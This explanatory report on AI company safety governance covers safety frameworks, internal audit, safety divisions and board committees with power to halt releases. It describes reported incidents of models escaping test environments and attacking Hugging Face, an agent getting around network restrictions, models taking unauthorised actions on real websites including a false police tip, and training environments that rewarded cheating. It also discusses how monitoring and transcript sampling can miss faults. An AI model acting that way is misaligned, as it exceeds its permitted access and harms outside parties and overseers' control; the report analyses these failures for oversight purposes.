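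Critics thought the steps were too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Over the six further generations of Claude that Häggström imagines, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. No company could bring about both through its own policy.

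### Whether written rules change behaviour

Reading a set of principles may not change what people do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories that each ended in an ethical decision, on matters such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. They told some participants to consider the code and compared their answers with those of a control group.

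The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for either students or professionals. Thilo Hagendorff later used this result in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), a review of 22 sets of AI guidelines, to argue that such documents have little influence on decisions.

The experiment may have missed a small effect, since each group contained only a few dozen professionals. It also measured what people said they would do in a story, a few minutes after seeing a general code. A frontier safety framework instead assigns someone a test and can hold up a release until that person has run it. The result is therefore better evidence against general principles, such as those signed at Dumfries House, than against frameworks.

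Research on other workplaces suggests that enforcing a code of conduct matters more than merely having one. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, combined 136 studies of unethical decisions at work. It found that having a code had no detectable effect after accounting for other influences, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices.

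Surgical checklists are an example of the same rule working in one place and apparently failing in another. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist. The hospitals had trained their teams and received help from the researchers. Ontario then told all its hospitals to use surgical checklists. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found that the death rate there had barely changed, from 0.71% to 0.65%, although the hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance. Some staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Neither study had a control group, so other changes could account for part of the difference.

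The evidence from AI companies is thinner and comes mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic reviewed its compliance after the first year of its policy and admitted several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. A company without a written rule would have had no deadline to check its testing against, and its staff might never have noticed the weak tests.

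Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, reasoning that rushed tests were worse. That may well be right, but it also meant the company relaxed a requirement it had missed.

A written threshold seems to have led Anthropic to do extra work in February 2026. The company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating research, but said it was becoming difficult to rule this out confidently. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.6's predecessor. A cautious company might have written the report without any policy, but because of the threshold, staff at least had to say whether the model had crossed it, and their uncertainty became public.

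### How companies have loosened their frameworks

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a framework, because early thresholds were partly guesses. But a company often learns that a rule is flawed just when the rule becomes a burden, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a change is a correction or an excuse.

In February 2025, Google added a caveat that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that protections at one company do little for society if other companies don't adopt them. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change first and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

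OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a category in the *Preparedness Framework*, choosing to handle it through usage rules and misuse investigations. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of some fine-tuned models, a change it had left out of its summary. Manipulation returned in May 2026, but only in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

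In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect models from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the standard was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from misusing models to make weapons. It said such people were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees were capable of theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing was poor, because Anthropic applied the standard for the first time eight days later, to Claude Opus 4.

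Some revisions have made frameworks stricter. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of risks and began requiring safety reviews before some large-scale internal uses of its models.

#### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

The most disputed change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy. Under the old policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. The new policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic instead promised regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, and delays that depend on what competitors do.

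Anthropic bases its case on the free-riding problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also defends the policy by arguing that such policies could become a minimum standard for later regulation, as its author had hoped, without being ironclad. Legislators can copy a practice that companies follow now even if one of those companies later abandons it.

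Critics reply that Anthropic had made a different promise. A commenter on the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong objected that Anthropic could have made the original commitment conditional on other companies, but clearly presented it as unconditional. Another commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its word, and asks why any other developer should now make such a commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. It still describes initial worry about the change, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

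Anthropic's argument about competitors is hard to dismiss, but the problem was already obvious in 2023, when the company wrote the first version of the policy. The company also says in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the commitment before anyone could see whether keeping it would lead to that situation.

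Later edits changed the acceleration threshold itself. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity, which is easier to double. In July it ruled out another case, in which progress stays steady only because AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Both edits either made the threshold harder to meet or ruled out an easier reading of it. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define. It declared the threshold met four months later, which suggests that the edits were not simply a way to avoid doing so.

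Companies could make it harder to loosen a framework when doing so would suit them. Anthropic's board must approve changes, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. OpenAI presents major changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* to two boards "for oversight", and may publish them up to 30 days afterwards. Neither arrangement gives outsiders time to object beforehand. A stronger rule would delay any weakening of a safeguard until 90 days after publication and keep the original safeguard in place for models already in training. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 from a wider range of insiders or postpone its release.

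## Setting up an internal safety division and internal audit

Employees who run the tests in a company's safety framework have a reason to rush them and interpret doubtful results generously if their manager has promised a release date. A company can reduce this conflict by having some of its safety staff report to someone else. Banks have long organised their risk staff this way, under a model called the three lines of defence.

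### The three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, described how AI companies could adopt the model in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). One group builds and tests the company's products, a separate risk or safety division challenges its work, and internal auditors check both. The table shows what each group might do when a company tests whether a new AI model can hack into computers.

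| Line | Who | Job in the hacking test | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product teams | Build a sealed test environment, run the test, and stop it if the model gets out | Head of research |
| Second | Safety division | Set the rules for sealing the environment, try to break out of it beforehand, and question the results | A safety executive who can go to the board |
| Third | Internal audit | Pick past tests at random and check whether both groups followed the rules | The board |

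Some safety researchers belong with the teams that develop the model. A team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is helping to make the product, so someone else should judge how well the training worked.

Schuett expected the three lines model to expose risks that nobody was covering and to help directors oversee management, though he acknowledged that evidence that it works is limited. In 2013, after the financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banking. Risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. An AI company could repeat the mistake if it created the three groups but gave its safety division no power to stop anything.

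### Designing an internal audit function

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls exist and work, and tell the board what they find. They do not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that internal auditors could identify ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

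*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the practical choices in setting up internal audit. It was written partly for companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires each signatory to make someone responsible for assuring the board that its risk management is adequate, but lets the company choose who. The White House accord also calls for an internal checking team.

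#### What to audit

Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues compared the three:

| Subject | Example question | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the hacking tests measure what the model can really do? | Quickly, as people find new ways to trick models | High; may delay a release |
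| Systems | Would the company's logs reveal an attempt to steal model weights? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Did anyone release a model despite an unresolved safety objection? | Slowest | Low |

Auditing governance alone takes few resources but can mislead. The credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but left a known software flaw unpatched, which hackers exploited in 2017. Outside evaluators already test many frontier models, so a company with a small audit team would probably learn more by starting with its systems and decisions.

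Gomez and colleagues suggest some simple checks. An auditor can compare the digital fingerprints of the model the safety team tested and the model customers received. If the fingerprints differ, the company released something it had not tested. An auditor can also ask for a documented case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a release. If nobody can find one, the framework may not be influencing decisions.

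#### Who does the work

A company's own employees know its systems and can examine secret material without taking it outside. But outsiders may doubt that employees can judge their own company impartially, and an auditor who has just moved from the safety team might have to check controls they helped design. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period for such moves. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it would have to receive sensitive information and may hope to sell the company other services.

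They favour a mixture of in-house and outsourced auditing, in which a chief audit executive on the company's staff plans the work and brings in specialists when needed. Arrangements can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. The case for a mixture rests on reasoning and on practice in other industries, since there are no results from AI companies to compare.

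#### How often

Most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between annual audits. They recommend adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks after an incident or a sudden change. Software can check some controls continuously, but someone then has to audit the software.

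Their sample plan allots 100 days to auditing the company's hacking tests, 100 to the filters that block harmful answers and 80 to its response to incidents. If these are days of one person's time, one or two full-time auditors could do all three. Repeating the first two audits for three releases a year would take 600 days, or about three full-time auditors. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but it would be harder to find people with the skills and to get busy engineers to answer their questions.

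#### Access to secrets

Professional standards expect internal auditors to see whatever they need. At an AI company this could include model weights, which a thief could use to run the model without safeguards. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as test methods and system documentation
- operational, such as interviews and incident records
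- technical, such as logs, test results and the weights

Without operational information, auditors can learn that a procedure exists but not whether anyone follows it. For the most sensitive technical material, Gomez and colleagues suggest a clean room, where auditors work on isolated computers that record their activity and prevent them from copying anything out. A company can also limit auditors' time and number of queries. OpenAI set such limits when it let the evaluator Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

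If the company still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only "limited assurance", and explain why. Directors would then know that the auditors might have found no problems because they saw too little evidence.

#### Does internal audit work?

Matthew Ege found in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2015) that companies with better internal audit functions were less likely to have managers caught in misconduct, even after he adjusted for the quality of the board and the external auditor. Honest managers may also be more willing to pay for good auditors, so audit probably explains only part of the difference.

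Schuett lists several limits of internal audit. Audits slow people down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. The last limit matters more in AI than in accounting because even AI specialists disagree about what good practice is.

### What a safety division needs

The safety division has to influence decisions as people make them, while auditors review them afterward. The division therefore needs a written mandate listing what it can decide by itself, such as refusing to let a test begin.

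Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example of safety work taking priority. In April 2026 the company's security team led a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which overrode other work, including research, where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Also in April, it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewarding models for cheating. This is the company's own account, but it is more convincing than a statement of values because moving that many engineers is expensive.

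The division also needs a budget that the head of research cannot cut, and a share of the company's computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", a fixed amount spread over four years. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of today's total is less than 7% of next year's and about 2% of the following year's. A percentage of each year's computing power would keep up with the models the team has to study.

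Safety staff need access to models well before release, including the versions that only employees use. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which try to comply with any request. Some internal systems can also change the company's code or start training runs. A division that tested only the version meant for customers could miss the most dangerous one. Companies may also update internal models continuously, so the results of a single test can soon be out of date.

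Finally, staff need a way to raise concerns with someone other than their own manager, and protection when they do. California's SB 53 provides some of both. Large developers must let employees who work on the most serious risks report dangers anonymously. They must also send those who report monthly updates and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. The law also forbids retaliation against these employees. New York's RAISE Act had no whistleblower protections when Kwon and Casper reviewed it in January 2026.

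The California channel has two gaps. It covers dangers that could lead to a catastrophe, which the law defines by a high threshold of deaths or damage, so an employee worried about weak monitoring might not know whether it applies. A quarter is also a long time to wait if a risky test is planned for next week. A company could fill both gaps by letting any safety employee write directly to a named director.

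### What blocks safety staff

Researchers have interviewed people on "responsible AI" teams, which mostly work on problems such as bias and privacy in products. In the most recent of three useful studies, *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Angelina Wang, Teresa Datta and John Dickerson asked 16 practitioners what led companies to take the work more seriously. Their answers varied and sometimes conflicted, and no approach worked reliably.

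For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues asked technology workers about the obstacles to AI ethics work. The workers had trouble getting attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. Their managers rewarded progress on numerical targets, and ethical problems are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on to find out what other teams were doing. Workers who objected to a product often took a personal risk.

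Bogdana Rakova and colleagues found similar problems in an older study, *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), for which they interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many described companies that acted mainly in response to outside pressure, with nobody clearly accountable and incentives that worked against them.

All three studies are small, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. The studies also predate the AI agents of 2026, and staff who test for biological weapons may have more influence than staff who work on bias. Still, OpenAI's safety testers reportedly ran into the launch problem in 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, leaders set a May launch date, and the company sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began. Safety staff felt pressed to finish their tests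 in a week, and one of them told *The Washington Post*, "We basically failed at the process."

### OpenAI: warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September *The New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Business Standard's version of the article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

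*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own investigation, the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. This is stronger evidence of a governance failure than the emails, because staff could see the specific problem. The two employees had warned about monitoring in general, so acting on their advice might not have prevented the attack.

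Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The spokesperson also said that the company had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve faster, according to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

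The warnings reached the top of the company, so a better reporting channel alone might have changed little. The employees needed someone with the authority to delay the test until monitoring was in place. Executives could still have overruled that person, but a good policy would have required them to give written reasons and tell the board. An internal auditor looking for unresolved objections could then have found that record.

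#### The dismissed safety staff

In the week of the *Times* report, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of a pattern of violating its rules on sensitive information. The company gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

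Korbak, however, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. The stated reason for firing Wang was that she had read an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. According to WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

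Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence. But Korbak, Wang and Balesni raised a problem that matters either way in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees. They wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", which left staff to guess what they could share with METR. They also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, which included setting out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

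A company could also have someone independent of management review any proposed dismissal of an employee who investigates incidents or works with auditors. The review would protect staff from retaliation and give the company a credible defence if it had good grounds for the dismissal.

### Anthropic: finding its own incidents, slowly

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review of actions its models had taken on real websites without permission. The review describes four kinds of action, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

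In one case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

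Anthropic did several things a good safety division should do. It looked for its own mistakes, published them, and stopped a whole category of activity while it worked on the problem. But it had already spent the summer investigating more serious incidents, in which Claude broke into outside computer systems during hacking tests, and its early fixes were too narrow. In August it paused hacking tests and searched the records of recent evaluations of unreleased models. That search would not have covered Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model had been on sale since October 2025.

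Anthropic also acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Small samples can easily miss rare faults. Suppose staff check 60 test runs chosen at random. If 5% of all runs have a fault, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If one run in 1,000 has a fault, the chance is only about 6%.

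A full search can also miss incidents if it starts from an incomplete list. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering files for METR, an outside reviewer, it noticed a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found no other incidents as serious.

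Internal auditors could do something similar all year. They could start from a list of every system with internet access, rather than from the last incident, and check who monitors each one. They could also recheck warnings that staff had dismissed. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments, which kept those environments in use for longer.

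### When companies close safety teams

OpenAI has closed or broken up several safety teams. It set up the Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, followed by several other safety staff, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the members more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The journalist Jeremy Kahn later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the 20% of computing power it had been promised.

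More departures followed. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that nearly half the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Nolan, 2025). This is one critic's count, and people leave young companies for many reasons.

In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven members. It called this a routine reorganisation for a fast-moving company and moved the members to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. Despite its name, the team mainly helped employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission, so closing it weakened checks on releases less than closing a testing team would have.

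OpenAI's explanation for breaking up Superalignment has some merit. Safety researchers who sit with product teams hear about plans earlier and can fix problems before a model is finished. But they may then answer to the managers whose work they are meant to question, and they count as builders under the three-lines model. The change is safer if a separate group keeps the power to challenge releases and inherits the old team's computing power and unfinished work. A company that announces such a reorganisation could publish a list of the old team's duties and who now has each one.

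### Signs that a division lacks influence

The following signs are a better guide to a safety division's power than its size, because a company can employ hundreds of researchers and ignore them. Each sign can, however, have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It has never delayed or changed a release | Release records | Builders fix problems before the final review |
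| Managers announce a launch date before testing begins | Schedules, invitations | They move the date when tests run late |
| Release managers set its budget, pay or promotions | Organisation chart | A director must approve any cuts |
| It receives a model after other staff have started using it | Access logs | The earlier version had very limited permissions |
| Executives reject warnings without written reasons | Emails, decision records | They fixed the problem another way |
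| Nobody takes over a closed team's duties | Reorganisation plans | The work was finished |

Most of this evidence is available to internal auditors but not to the public. A company could give outsiders a rough idea of its safety division's influence by publishing how often the division asked for a delay each year and how often it got one. A division that got eight of the ten delays it asked for clearly has some influence. If it never asked for one, the auditors should find out whether its staff had no concerns or had stopped expecting anyone to listen.

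## Giving a steering or board committee the power to stop a release

A safety division that wants to delay a release needs someone with the authority to order it. At most AI companies that person is the chief executive, who also has to bring in revenue and keep up with competitors. Several companies have given committees a share of this authority. A committee's power depends on who can dismiss its members, what information they receive, and whether a model is released if they do nothing.

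### Four kinds of body

| Body | Who appoints and removes members | What it sees | What it can decide | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory ethics board, such as Axon's | Company managers, who can also close it | Whatever managers show it | Nothing; it gives advice | Managers, by ignoring it |
| Management steering committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Detailed test results and safeguards | Usually what to recommend | Chief executive |
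| Board safety committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The full board | Briefings from managers, and what it asks for | Whatever its charter allows, sometimes including a halt | The full board |
| Outside trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees elect new ones | Notice of some major decisions, and what the company supplies | Who fills certain board seats | A large enough majority of shareholders, by rewriting the trust |

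Only a board committee is likely to have both the legal authority to stop a release and enough time to use it. Internal auditors should also report their findings to this committee. The White House accord calls for such a committee, made up of independent directors.

A committee's name is a poor guide to whether it can stop a release. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI described its planned "Frontier Risk Council" as an advisory group, although the name suggests a body that could block a model. The council would bring experienced cyber defenders into close contact with OpenAI's staff.

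### Advisory boards at Google and Axon

Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members included a philosopher, a privacy economist and Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The economist withdrew within days, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met. Because the council had no power over any product, its members had little to contribute besides their judgment and reputations, and a dispute over one member's reputation was enough to end it.

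Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against using face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and on 5 June Axon said it was pausing the project.

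The Axon members achieved more by resigning than by voting. But advisers can resign only once, and a company that has lost most of its critics will hear fewer objections next time.

### Management councils at Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects and models against the company's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council, which works on extreme risks from future systems. Senior executives have led both councils. They know the models well and can meet quickly, but they work for the chief executive, whose plans they might need to block.

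In its 2014 deal to buy DeepMind, Google had promised a more independent body, an ethics board, but it never published a list of the members. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more autonomy. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer have led its Responsible AI Council, and a board committee oversees responsible AI along with other public policy matters. Under the company's 2025 framework, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on the riskiest models.

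Microsoft and OpenAI also shared a Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed OpenAI's most powerful models before either company deployed them. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, without going to the board first. The company denied this when *The New York Times* asked about it in 2024, then investigated and confirmed it, adding that the board had approved the tests afterwards. The board's formal powers had no effect because nobody consulted it before the test. If the deployment software had required the board's electronic approval, someone would have had to bypass that check to run the test.

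### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board had unusually strong formal powers in 2023. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the company, its legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and investors had no votes. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

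Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter. Late on 21 November the company announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

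The dispute was only partly about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors could not rely on having the information they needed to decide when to use their power to stop a release.

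### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), two weeks after the leaders of its Superalignment team left. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Four directors, including Altman, led the committee, and five of OpenAI's technical and policy staff also sat on it. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions as chief executive.

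That arrangement lasted less than four months. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced on 16 September that the committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee, and it gained authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

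State officials made this authority harder to remove. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. In return they obtained several conditions:

- The committee remains part of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors.
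- Kolter does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive its information.
- When directors decide safety and security questions, they consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model's measured risks are within OpenAI's own limits.

On paper, the last condition matters most because it lets the committee stop a release even when the developer has passed all its own tests, which may be weak.

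Accounts differ on whether the committee must approve each release. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, however, OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and the committee oversees it. Both accounts can be true if the committee can stop any release but does not need to approve each one.

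No public record shows that the committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it had stepped in, because its proceedings are confidential. Сизов reports that Kolter had also made no public comment on OpenAI's security incidents of summer 2026.

#### Paul Christiano joins

Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September 2026. He had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described the figures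 as subjective beliefs. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Two months later he was more worried. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to stop some of their work on algorithms "right now". His committee may not be able to order that at OpenAI. The attorneys general listed halting releases among its powers, but research on algorithms takes place long before a release. The committee could perhaps argue that a research pause is a safeguard it has the power to require, but OpenAI's executives might dispute that.

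### Who stopped OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI halted or slowed its own work several times between July and September 2026. It has said a good deal about why, but much less about who made each decision.

| When | What stopped or slowed | Who decided, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Some uses of frontier models in research, then two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models | "We" |
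| 7 August | Development of Astra, a new model | The company, as its framework required |
| 20 September | One training run | Human reviewers |
| 25 September | Training of the latest models | The company |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company; its head of safety systems gave the reasons |

The fullest account of the summer pause is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the account on 18 August. The document uses "we" throughout and does not name an executive who ordered the pause or mention the Safety and Security Committee.

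The reason for Astra's delay is clearer. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, so it slowed development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required. That rule had been written more than a year earlier, which left less to argue about in August. OpenAI released Astra about a month later. If the committee can block any release, it either supported this one or let it pass.

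On 20 September an OpenAI training agent got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) summarises the company's technical report on the incident. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later but took two and a half hours to end the run. In August OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, they seem to have missed the limit by a wide margin. Even so, they acted far faster than a committee of part-time directors could have.

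OpenAI then paused training of its latest models altogether. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

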